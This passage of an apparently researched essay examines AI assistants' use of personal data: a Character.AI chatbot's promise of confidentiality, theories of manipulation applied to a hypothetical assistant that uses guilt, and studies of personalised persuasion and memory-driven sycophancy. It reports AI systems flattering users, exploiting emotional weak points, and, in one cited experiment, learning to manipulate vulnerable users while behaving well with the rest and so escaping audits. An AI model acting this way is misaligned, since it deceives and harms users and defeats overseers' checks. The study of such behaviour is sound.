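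If the man had told his worry to a Character.AI chatbot, he might have had unusually strong reason to expect discretion. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes a chatbot that posed as a therapist when two consumer groups tested it: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Character.AI argues that its privacy policy already permits the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a digest of news reports. The company may be right about the policy, but users learn the norms of a conversation mostly from the conversation itself, and this chatbot had promised confidentiality.

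Under contextual integrity, the company's best defence is that the service will continue. If the buyer runs the same characters for the same users, the information keeps its original purpose, as a patient's file does when a new doctor takes over the practice. But the new doctor has a duty of confidentiality, and the buyer does not take on a therapist's duty just because a chatbot played a therapist. Deleting everything would hurt users who value their chat histories. Character.AI could have respected both these users and those who objected to the transfer by asking each person whether to transfer or delete their chats, though this would have made the platform less valuable to its creditors.

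A coalition of states and the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman to advise on the sale. At the end of October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. OpenAI's European policy also allows it to pass personal data to a successor in a bankruptcy, so people who confide in ChatGPT could one day be in the same position.

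## When does tailoring a service to a person become manipulation?

A company that never shares a user's profile with anyone can still use it to influence that user. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement, but philosophers and legal scholars disagree about the exact test. Consider one user, Ruth, and four things that software might do with what it has learned about her:

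- Her assistant remembers that she likes blunt answers, and writes bluntly.
- Ruth has told the assistant that she wants to get fitter. She is most likely to go for a run if it mentions exercise just after her last meeting of the day, so it brings up exercise then, without explaining why.
- The assistant's makers have instructed it to find out which emotional appeals get each user to exercise, and to use them. Guilt works on Ruth, so when she skips a run, the assistant reminds her that she promised her daughter she would get in shape.
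- A video app ranks videos by how long it expects each viewer to watch. Ruth stays longer when videos make her feel like a neglectful mother, so the app shows her more of them. Nobody at the company planned this or knows about it.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. Persuasion gives us reasons to weigh and coercion leaves us only one acceptable option, but in both cases we know what is happening and make the decision ourselves. A manipulator steers the decision without our realising it, usually by exploiting a weakness such as a bias or a sore point.

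An influence can be open even if people don't know exactly how it works. Smokers who see a frightening photograph on a cigarette packet can guess that health officials want to put them off smoking. In Susser and colleagues' example, the influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid officials to print the photographs so that smokers would turn to drink.

The philosopher Moti Gorin offers a counterexample to the idea that manipulation must be hidden. A man competing for promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness until she relapses. This looks like manipulation, even though he makes no secret of his aim. Susser and colleagues reply to cases of this kind that if the target couldn't resist, she was coerced, and if she could, she merely acted on bad reasons. But it's hard to call this coercion, since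 he never threatened her.

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Cass Sunstein (2015) calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He thinks manipulation can happen in the open. By his definition, it also comes in degrees, so subliminal advertising, which bypasses deliberation altogether, is more manipulative than a slanted description, which only biases it.

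Susser and colleagues object to the word "sufficiently" in Sunstein's definition of manipulation. They argue that if the police are justified in tricking a kidnapper, the definition implies that the trick engaged his reason sufficiently and so wasn't manipulation. Sunstein had already answered this in a footnote to his 2015 draft, where he explains that the word refers to how much someone deliberates, not whether the influence is justified.

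*Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) describes manipulation as influence that does not respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. But Sunstein notes that someone who talks to adults as if they were children fails to respect that capacity without necessarily manipulating them. He doubts that any single definition can cover every case.

Robert Noggle's 1996 account of manipulation covers emotions and desires as well as reasoning. As Susser and colleagues summarise it, beliefs should ideally be true, desires should be for things we have reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals, as the manipulator understands them. This explains how a seducer who fakes devotion can manipulate someone, even though people don't normally fall in love by deliberating.

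Noggle's account has trouble with well-meant schemes. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who loves martinis and plans an evening of drinking, although she agrees she shouldn't. Her friends know she worries about her weight, so they post articles about alcohol's calories where she will see them, and she decides not to drink. The friends have moved her closer to the ideals in Noggle's account, but she might well feel manipulated if she found out why they posted the articles.

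Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons they have for doing so. For example, a car salesman tells a buyer to imagine what his colleagues will think when they see him in the car. The car may suit the buyer, but the salesman would have used the same line if it didn't.

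This definition seems to cover too much. A host who dims the lights to relax her guests doesn't care whether dim light shows them a reason to relax, yet few people would call her manipulative. Klenk accepts that his account covers many ordinary interactions, including much of commerce, and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. This is consistent, but it means Ruth would need a separate theory to decide whether she has anything to complain about.

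### Where the accounts disagree

The table applies each account to Ruth's four cases.

| Manipulation is | Remembering her tone | Timing the exercise reminder | Using guilt | The feed that learned to use guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, if the company hides the timing | Yes, if the company hides why the assistant chose guilt | No, because nobody meant to hide anything |
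| Influence that does not respect reflective choice | No | Only if it picks moments when she is least able to think | Yes | Probably |
| An attempt to make someone fall short of ideals | No | No | Only if the company thinks the guilt is undeserved | No, because nobody is attempting it |
| Influence that does not care about showing reasons | Only if the aim is to keep her as a customer by whatever works | Only if the company would use the timing regardless of whether it showed her reasons | Yes | Yes |

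The remembered tone is the easiest case. Ruth knows about it, and it doesn't interfere with her reasoning or mislead her. Only Klenk's account leaves room for doubt, because it makes the answer depend on why the company built the feature.

The exercise reminder is harder to judge. On Noggle's account, it is not manipulative, because Ruth has good reason to want to run. On the hidden-influence account, a good aim doesn't excuse a hidden method, as in the case of the calorie articles. But writers who share that account differ on what has to be hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on warning chatbot users about manipulative tactics, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that is itself hidden from the user. The reminder is not manipulation by that definition, because Ruth knows that the assistant is trying to get her to exercise.

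It also matters why she is receptive at that moment. In the shorter *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum make exploiting vulnerabilities part of the definition of manipulation. Being free at the end of the working day is hardly a vulnerability, and it gives Ruth time to think, so Sunstein would have little to object to either. A moment of self-doubt, however, is a vulnerability. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported that a leaked Facebook document described how the company could tell when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless". Susser and colleagues consider it clearly manipulative to aim advertisements at such moments. Facebook denied offering this kind of targeting to advertisers.

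Susser and colleagues are relatively lenient about messages that Uber sent to drivers who tried to stop work, such as one telling a driver that he was $10 away from making $330. The target was arbitrary, but drivers could see what Uber was doing, and the company had not tailored the messages much to individuals. They would worry if Uber had secretly timed the messages to when a driver's bills were due. Klenk applies a different test to reminders from the meditation app Headspace. He would call them manipulative if the designers would have sent them just to keep people using the app, whether or not the reminders showed users a reason to meditate.

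Accounts of manipulation come closest to agreeing about the use of guilt. Sunstein thinks that making people feel guilty can manipulate them without any trickery, but he makes an exception for sincere emotion. If a girl cries because her mother plans to miss her school play, her tears tell her mother something relevant to the decision. Ruth's assistant mentions her daughter because doing so gets results, not to tell Ruth how her daughter feels.

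On the hidden-influence account, an open guilt trip isn't manipulation, and Ruth can probably tell that the message is meant to make her feel guilty. But she can't see that the assistant tried several appeals and chose guilt because it affected her most. If the company told her this, the messages would no longer count as manipulation on this account, even if they made her feel just as bad. Klenk objects that the account makes manipulation depend on how much the victim notices, and encourages governments to educate users when they should be restraining companies.

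Noggle's 1996 account has a different gap. Under it, whether the company manipulates Ruth depends on whether the company believes her guilt is undeserved, and the company probably has no opinion about how guilty she should feel. Klenk's account is designed for this kind of indifference. In later work that Sunstein discusses, Noggle also counts as manipulation pressure that makes someone react to a small loss as if it were much larger. That would apply to Ruth if skipping one run came to feel like betraying her daughter.

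### Manipulation that nobody intended

The feed raises the question of whether manipulation requires a manipulator. Susser and colleagues think it does. People accept that causes they don't notice affect their choices, but they don't expect others to meddle with those choices on purpose. Sunstein's broadest definition doesn't mention intention, and one of his examples is a platform that learns what each user will click on and seems to make some of them addicted. His narrower definitions require an intention to affect thought or action, which the video company has because it wants Ruth to keep watching. The company also meets Klenk's test, since it doesn't care whether the videos give her any reason to keep watching.

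Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, break the problem into four features that a definition might include.

| Feature | What it means | Does Ruth's feed have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing the user increases the reward the system receives in training | Yes, because her guilt leads to longer viewing |
| Intent | The system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective | Disputed |
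| Covertness | The user is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | Yes, and the company is unaware of it too |
| Harm | The user would have been better off without the influence | Probably |

Engineers can find a system's incentives by drawing a diagram of what affects what. If a path runs from the system's action, through the user's state of mind, to the system's reward, the system has an incentive to change that state of mind. This is how a recommender can gain from changing its users' preferences. A system with such an incentive won't necessarily act on it, because it may have too little data or training to learn that influencing users increases its reward.

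Intent is meant to identify systems that reliably act on such incentives, and Carroll and colleagues stress that it implies nothing about whether a machine has a mind. One of them, Henry Ashton, has proposed a test based on criminal law. A system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Ruth's feed could have shown other videos. It predicts and records how long she watches, and longer viewing raises its score, so by this test it intends to keep her watching. But it cannot observe guilt, so it doesn't intend to make her feel guilty, even if guilt is what keeps her watching.

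Leaving intent out of the definition causes a different problem, because accidents can then count as manipulation. While a feed is still learning, it tries some videos more or less at random. If one of these happens to make Ruth feel guilty and keeps her watching, the influence is covert, harmful and rewarded, but it is also an accident. Carroll and colleagues think a definition that includes such cases is too loose. Their objection no longer holds once the feed has learned that these videos keep her watching and shows them to her every evening. It would be another sign of intent if the feed adapted when its methods stopped working, for instance by switching to frightening videos once Ruth no longer responded to guilt.

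Covertness is also hard to define. Olof-Ors and Smit conclude that data-driven platforms manipulate people because they modify behaviour without users' knowledge or consent. But many users have some idea of how they are being influenced. Klenk describes Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter favours emotional posts and knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her. She still comes away angrier at the left. Carroll and colleagues see no general answer to how much a user must know before an influence stops being covert, since even designers don't fully understand what their systems have learned.

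A person can also be to blame for effects they didn't intend. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate without being aware of any intention to do so, if they pursue an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that foreseeable harm could replace intent, as it does in negligence law. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, would keep intent in order to distinguish deliberate from incidental manipulation.

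Separating the two is more useful for deciding how much to blame a company than for deciding whether Ruth has a complaint. If manipulation always required a human plan, a company could avoid the charge by never checking what its feed had learned. A company that builds software to find whatever keeps each viewer watching can expect it to find some viewers' weak points. Carroll and colleagues likewise insist that designers are responsible for the safety of systems whose behaviour they can't fully predict.

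Klenk also raises the possibility that machines can only influence people manipulatively, because they cannot aim to show anyone reasons. In 2021 he based this partly on the view that most AI systems do not understand causes, let alone reasons. That view is harder to defend for current assistants, which can set out the arguments for and against a plan in detail. It still fits a feed that only ranks videos by expected viewing time.

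### Personalised nudging and ordinary tact

A nudge is a way of presenting options that predictably changes what people choose without ruling out any of them or significantly changing people's financial incentives. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level nudges every customer in the same way, whereas the exercise reminder is a nudge fitted to Ruth. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls nudges that continually adapt to each person's data "hypernudges".

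Defenders can say that tailoring a nudge to a person is ordinary tact. A friend waits until we have eaten before raising a difficult subject, and a teacher chooses examples that a particular pupil will care about. Neither announces what they are doing, and we would think less of them if they ignored what they knew about us. The reminder also has to arrive at some time, and choosing a bad one would not show Ruth more respect. Carroll and colleagues add that almost any AI system that deals with people will influence them. A program that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises would be useless if it didn't influence the student, and a person can ask a recommender to get them to learn more maths.

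Sunstein writes that, from the standpoint of welfare, the main objection to manipulation is that people usually know their own interests best. This objection is weaker when the influencer is well informed and cares about the person's welfare. An assistant with years of Ruth's history may be well informed, but it is less certain that the company behind it cares about her welfare, because the company also wants her to keep using the product.

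These arguments show that adapting to someone is not manipulative in itself. They justify adjusting tone and timing better than they justify using guilt. For example, we would not consider it tactful for a friend to keep notes on which of our insecurities made us give in.

Critics reply that companies have advantages no friend has. Susser and colleagues point out that platforms combine one person's record with patterns from whole populations, which may reveal weaknesses the person can't see. A service can also test ten wordings on thousands of people like Ruth before it writes to her. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that manipulation is ancient but may take on a new quality when algorithms have enough data to choose the input most likely to influence a particular person.

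A considerate reminder doesn't become manipulative just because a million people get one. But scale and personalisation together make bad influence harder to catch. If a friend keeps making Ruth feel guilty, her sister may notice and say something, but nobody else sees what the assistant writes to her. The company may not see it either. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who warns that firms can generate so many personalised versions of a message that they may be unable to monitor them all or recover them later.

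Unequal knowledge alone doesn't make influence wrong. Doctors know more than their patients, but a patient can ask why the doctor said something and usually get an honest answer. One way to test an assistant is to ask whether its method would still work if the assistant explained it to the user. Suggesting exercise after Ruth's last meeting would still work if the assistant told her it chose that time because she is usually free then. If it told her that it had mentioned her daughter because guilt motivates her, the next such message would probably have less effect.

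Some objectionable influences would pass this test. Klenk imagines Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she is getting them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision. She would learn nothing new from an explanation, and she needs a way to stop the advertisements.

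## Does knowing the user make an AI system more persuasive or more flattering?

Ruth has more reason to worry about her assistant's use of guilt if knowing a person gives a system more influence over them. Researchers have tested this for persuasion, where the system tries to win a person over to its position, and for sycophancy, where it shifts towards theirs. So far, the evidence that a profile makes assistants agree too readily is stronger than the evidence that it makes them much more persuasive.

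### Debates with personal facts

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold short online debates. Each person argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, against either another participant or GPT-4, an OpenAI model. In half the debates, the opponent received information on the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

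Participants debated either a person or GPT-4, and some opponents had personal facts about the participant. When the opponent was GPT-4 with these facts, the odds that a participant ended up closer to the opponent's view were 81% higher than when the opponent was a person without them (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). The odds were 22% higher with GPT-4 without the facts and 16% lower with a person who had them, but chance could explain both of these differences.

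The 81% figure combines the advantages of being GPT-4 and of having personal facts. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts isolates the second advantage, and the odds are 49% higher with them. The researchers originally reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04). Their *Author Correction* (2026), published in September, corrected a miscalculation and changed the P value to 0.07, with an interval from 3% lower odds to 128% higher. They now say that this comparison alone can't establish that personal facts made GPT-4 more persuasive.

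A much larger set of experiments found a clear but very small effect. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models, most of which tried to change their minds on a political issue. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The researchers personalised the models in three ways:

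- They put the person's initial opinion, and the reasons the person gave for it, into the model's instructions.
- They trained models on earlier conversations together with those opinions and nine demographic and political facts.
- They used the same information to train a reward model, which picked the most promising of several possible replies.

Without personalisation, conversations with a model moved opinions by 8.5 points compared with a control group. Personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalisation method added more than 1 point. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to persuade. The changes that made models most persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

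### Why the two results look so different

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the size of the studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ between two groups, an experiment needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people in each group, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their answers. About 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, so Salvi and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about a third of a standard deviation. If answers in the British experiments had a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a difference of 0.43 would take about 35,000 people per group. The debate study could easily have missed an effect that small, and its wide interval is compatible with one.

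The type of personal data doesn't explain the difference in the obvious way, because Hackenburg and colleagues' models had information on what people thought about the issue and why, which should help more than information on their age and job.

The difference in format is a more plausible explanation. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, so its choice of argument may have mattered a lot. The models in the British study could present many facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and someone who hears that many will probably hear the few that matter most to them without any tailoring. Neither team tested this explanation.

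A model also gets information about a person from the conversation itself. If someone writes that they oppose a tax because of their mother's pension, the model can address that worry without a profile. The groups without personalisation therefore got some tailoring too, and both studies measured only the added effect of giving the model information about a person beforehand.

### True and false profiles in charity appeals

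A profile could also make an AI system more persuasive by helping it avoid appeals that don't suit the reader. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed each participant six short appeals for cancer charities, some written by GPT-4.5 and some by people. Some appeals were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a very different person. For example, an older, religious, conservative man might see an appeal meant for a young, secular, left-wing woman. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or give some of it to the charities.

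In the first experiment, with 658 people, appeals tailored to the reader raised no more than generic ones, but appeals meant for someone else raised less. In the second, with 642 people and new human writers, appeals tailored to the reader each received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic appeals and 11.0% for those meant for someone else, so an accurate profile raised about a quarter of a cent more.

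Readers' ratings showed a different pattern. In the second experiment, readers rated GPT-4.5's fitted and generic appeals as equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7) and the misdirected ones as less so (4.55). Comparing only true and false profiles would have suggested that the true profile helped, when the whole difference came from the false profile making appeals less persuasive. Ratings can also be a poor guide to behaviour. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on chatbots that adapt to users' bodily signals, reviews experiments in which an agent's style changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing what they gave.

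### Five days of advice

The experiments described so far tested persuasion within a single session. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no personal information, another's had summaries of the previous days' conversations, and the third's had a description drawn from a long survey the person had filled in.

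People noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot, regret sharing information with it, or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. The group whose chatbot had memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions (0.17 standard deviations), and the number of personal details they disclosed grew faster from day to day. These two results are tentative because the researchers had not planned the analyses in advance and did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

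On the first day, both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it presumptuous when a model seems to know them too soon. But the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet, only instructions to personalise, and the researchers acknowledge that those instructions may explain the difference.

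More time does not guarantee more influence either. In a field experiment from November 2026, eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion had little effect on political views (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*).

### Which models became more agreeable

Memory can make an assistant sycophantic in a different way from ordinary flattery. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes assistants that rely on a user's past views, even ones the question doesn't mention, when they should follow the current evidence.

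Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied this with real conversations. Over two weeks, 38 American college students each asked a chatbot roughly 90 of their everyday questions. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, each ending in a question such as "Was I wrong?" They adapted the dilemmas from posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

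Each model answered under three conditions: with no background, with a student's chats, and with a memory profile distilled from those chats. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no background | Change with the student's chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
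| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The researchers suspect that the large increases with memory profiles came more from the instruction to personalise the answer, which they supplied with each profile, than from the information about the student. Unrelated, machine-written conversations also increased sycophancy, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT-4.1 Mini. The Llama results are the least reliable, because the model produced gibberish with 38% of the students' chats, which the researchers had to exclude.

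Accurate knowledge of the user did seem to matter when the models explained political issues. Students rated, on a four-point scale, how closely each explanation matched their own views. Having the chats made no difference on average, but explanations matched more closely when the model had correctly inferred the student's views. Models that inferred their views very accurately scored a quarter to half a point higher than models that could infer nothing.

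### When assistants use memory too much

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,700 questions built from long simulated conversations involving 20 people. Some have nothing to do with the user's profile, so a good answer would leave it out. Others invite the assistant to accept a falsehood, take the user's side in a dilemma or confirm something the user never told it. The rest test whether the assistant keeps returning to the same personal details.

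Models with memory scored 26% to 61% lower than the same models without it. Part of this drop was inevitable, because models without memory can't bring up irrelevant memories and so scored almost perfectly on the questions that tested for this. The questions containing falsehoods are more informative. On a scale where 100 means complete resistance, GPT-4o mini scored 81 without memory and between 38 and 44 with it, depending on the memory system. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89 to between 56 and 62.

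The simplest system, which just searches past conversations, did less damage overall than the more elaborate ones, which summarise conversations and build a profile of the user. Hu and colleagues also found that systems retrieved memories even for unrelated questions, and that models gave those memories more than twice as much weight as the question, after adjusting for length.

*PersistBench* (2026) tested five models on 200 questions designed to test for sycophancy, with memory on and off. Turning memory off reduced sycophancy substantially, but the models still failed about 30% of the time. The language model that judged the answers could see the stored memories in both cases, so with memory off it may have marked some answers as pandering to a belief that the tested model had never been told about.

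### The right profile or any profile?

An assistant might become more agreeable because it knows something about this user, or because any personal description prompts it to be friendly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, designed an experiment at Meta to separate these explanations:

1. They took 953 invented people from a public dataset. Each had a one-paragraph profile and a long chat history.
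2. They generated 3,298 messages, each written for one of these people and meant to tempt an assistant into agreeing with a claim. They labelled the claims in advance, for example as false, disputed or impossible to check.
3. They gave each message to 14 models with no profile, with the profile of the person it was written for, and with the profile of someone as different as possible in age, gender, occupation, politics and ethnicity.
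4. A language model then marked whether each answer failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting.
5. For each model and message, they compared the answers given with the different profiles.

If the profile's accuracy doesn't matter, another person's profile should increase agreement about as much as the user's own. The researchers also tested the effect of conversations of about 32,000 tokens, or roughly 20,000 words.

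| What the model received before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The right person's profile | +7.0 |
| The wrong person's profile | +0.3 (could be chance) |
| The right person's chats | +1.7 |
| The wrong person's chats | +2.2 |
| Unrelated maths, science and coding questions | −1.5 |

Giving a model the user's own profile raised inappropriate agreement from about 22% of answers to about 29%, while someone else's profile made almost no difference. When the model was given chats, it hardly mattered whose they were. All 14 models agreed more when given the user's profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profile also mattered less in long conversations, adding only 1.8 points when the user's own chats came between the profile and the message.

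This is good evidence that the content of a profile affects the model's response, but it doesn't quite show that knowing the user does. The people are invented, so a profile is "right" only because the message was written to match it. Suppose a nurse cites her experience in support of a false claim about vaccines. A profile that describes a nurse supports her claim to that experience, while one that describes a retired farmer does not. The model may be responding to this match between profile and message, which would be missing when a real nurse asks about her tax return.

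### Training on approval

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also examined three public datasets in which people had chosen the best of two or more replies, as they do when developers collect data to train chatbots. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Often the extra agreement was justified because the user was right. But when users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on models' answers. For such claims in a dataset designed to capture diverse values, people preferred the less agreeable reply more often, by 2.3 points.

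The preference for agreeable replies was stronger when the user seemed closed to disagreement. A model trained on these judgements could therefore learn to correct open-minded users and give in to the others. Consistent with this, even without a profile, the 14 models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% from those who seemed open to it. This is a correlation, and the messages may have differed in other ways.

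Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested the idea more directly in 2024 by training language models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them without being told to, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This would be hard to catch, because an auditor who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of finding none with a vulnerable user. A stored profile might make such users easier to identify, but the experiment did not test that.

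In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signals that had kept sycophancy in check. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of users make the sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so in general.

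### An experiment with people's own profiles

None of these studies tested anything like an assistant that has heard about someone's marriage, debts and illnesses for ten years. The persuasion experiments mostly used basic demographic facts or opinions collected minutes earlier. They also didn't let a system learn by trial and error what works on a particular person, as Ruth's assistant did. A record of what has worked on her might be far more useful to a persuader than a list of facts about her. But it might help less than people fear, because someone who has used an assistant for years may have learned when to ignore it.

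A better experiment would recruit several thousand volunteers who had used an assistant with memory for at least two years. Whenever one of them asked for advice, the assistant would draft one reply using the person's full profile, one using only basic facts such as age and occupation, and one using no profile. The instructions would be identical, so only the information about the user would vary. The user would see one draft, chosen at random. Judges who didn't know which draft was which would decide whether each one agreed with the user more than it should. This would measure flattery on questions people really ask, instead of on messages designed to provoke it.

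Researchers could test persuasion by having participants first choose goals, such as walking more or saving money, and then letting the assistant encourage them with or without the profile. They would record steps and savings as well as opinions. To study slower effects, they could randomly assign new users to have memory on or off for several years and follow their major decisions. They would also need to record these users' aims at the start and ask again long after switching the memory off, because the assistant might change what the users want.

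The long trial would be difficult to run because people whose assistant had no memory might confide less or stop using it, and those who stayed would no longer be a fair comparison group. The test of flattery would be much easier, since companies already have the profiles and can generate the extra drafts for the judges alone.

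## Can a person consent to being profiled for years?

Volunteers for a trial of assistant memory lasting several years would read a form explaining what the researchers planned to record, and they could ask questions before signing. Most users of the same assistant just accept the terms of service and find memory already on. The company may still say they consented. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd calls consent "moral magic" because it can turn a theft into a gift. If users really have agreed to years of profiling, many complaints about surveillance lose their force.

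### The usual conditions

Modern rules on informed consent come from medicine and developed mostly after the Nuremberg trials of Nazi doctors. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) lists the core conditions as adequate information, voluntary choice and the capacity to decide. Most accounts add that people must understand the information and be free to withdraw.

Memory in AI assistants is fairly voluntary. In 2019 the German competition authority ruled that Facebook had abused its dominant position by making people accept tracking on other websites and apps as a condition of using it. ChatGPT and Claude users, by contrast, can turn memory off and keep using the assistant. But someone who never opens the settings hasn't chosen memory. Dash and colleagues found that users ask for very few of the entries in ChatGPT's memory, and two larger collections confirm this. Users had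 asked for 4.6% of the entries in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) and 0.6% of those Garimella examined in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*.

A person's competence to consent can change over time. A woman who calmly leaves memory on in March may confide in her assistant during a breakdown in November, when she is in no state to agree to anything important, but the company treats her choice in March as covering both months. Garimella had a language model label 12,112 memories from 766 people who had donated their ChatGPT records. It put 84 memories, from 46 people, in a highly sensitive group that included mental-health crises, addiction and signs that the user was a minor.

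### What users know about memory

Companies publish general information about memory, but many users don't seem to know it. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), some people believed a chatbot's memory lasts only one conversation, and some started new chats to clear it. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) questioned 20 people in a study of AI-assisted software development. Fifteen knew that ChatGPT could carry information from one conversation to another, but only 12 knew about features that control this, such as Memory or Temporary Chat. With so few participants, the true share who know about these features could be from about 36% to 81%. People who write software with ChatGPT also probably know more about it than most users.

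Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users for *AI Never Forgets*, and most were unpleasantly surprised by what ChatGPT remembered about them. People also overestimate how well their data is protected. In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) cites a 2014 survey in which 52% of respondents wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy keeps everything it collects confidential.

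Informed users might still agree to be profiled. *REMORA* (2026), a paper on a voice assistant that helps people recall conversations, includes a survey of 50 people. Of these, 92% were at least slightly concerned about a system storing their conversations, but 64% answered "yes" or "maybe" to an assistant that would listen with their consent.

Users who look up their own profile may see only part of it. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) had two invented people with unusual personal details chat with five assistants in June and July 2026. After ordinary conversations, the assistants' answers to specific questions about these people covered more of the 83 kinds of detail than the assistants' memory pages did, by an average of 21 percentage points. The gap was 31 points for ChatGPT and zero for Claude. Gemini had no such page at the time, though Google has since begun adding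 one.

### Agreeing to inferences that do not exist yet

A patient who agrees to a cholesterol test knows what the laboratory will look for, even though she doesn't know what the result will be. If the laboratory also tested her blood for HIV, she could fairly object that she never agreed to that. Someone who turns on an AI system's memory and leaves it on for ten years can't know in advance what the system will look for, and neither can the company that runs it.

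The philosopher Onora O'Neill has pointed out that people consent to things under particular descriptions. A user may agree to an assistant "remembering useful details" without agreeing to it "recording that her marriage is failing", although one entry could fit both descriptions.

No description of profiling can list every inference a system will make. Surgical patients don't have to approve each stitch, and a user who lets an assistant remember her diet has surely agreed to it working out that she dislikes fish. She can therefore consent to inferences without knowing exactly what they will be, as long as she knows what kind to expect. It is harder to say she has consented to a kind she had no reason to expect, such as Target's estimates of pregnancy from lotion purchases. Solove doubts that people can predict which inferences these will be, and writes that after more than 25 years of studying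 privacy, he can't confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell.

### Many small disclosures

In a puzzle that the philosopher Warren Quinn published in 1990, a man wears a device that can cause him pain. Each week he may turn it up one setting for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so taking the money always seems sensible. Eventually he is rich and in such agony that he would give back every dollar to return to zero.

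Confiding in an assistant can have the same structure. Suppose each fact a user discloses brings her 1 unit of benefit, and a profile of $n$ facts exposes her to an expected harm of $0.01n^2$. The net value of the profile is

$$V(n) = n - 0.01n^2$$

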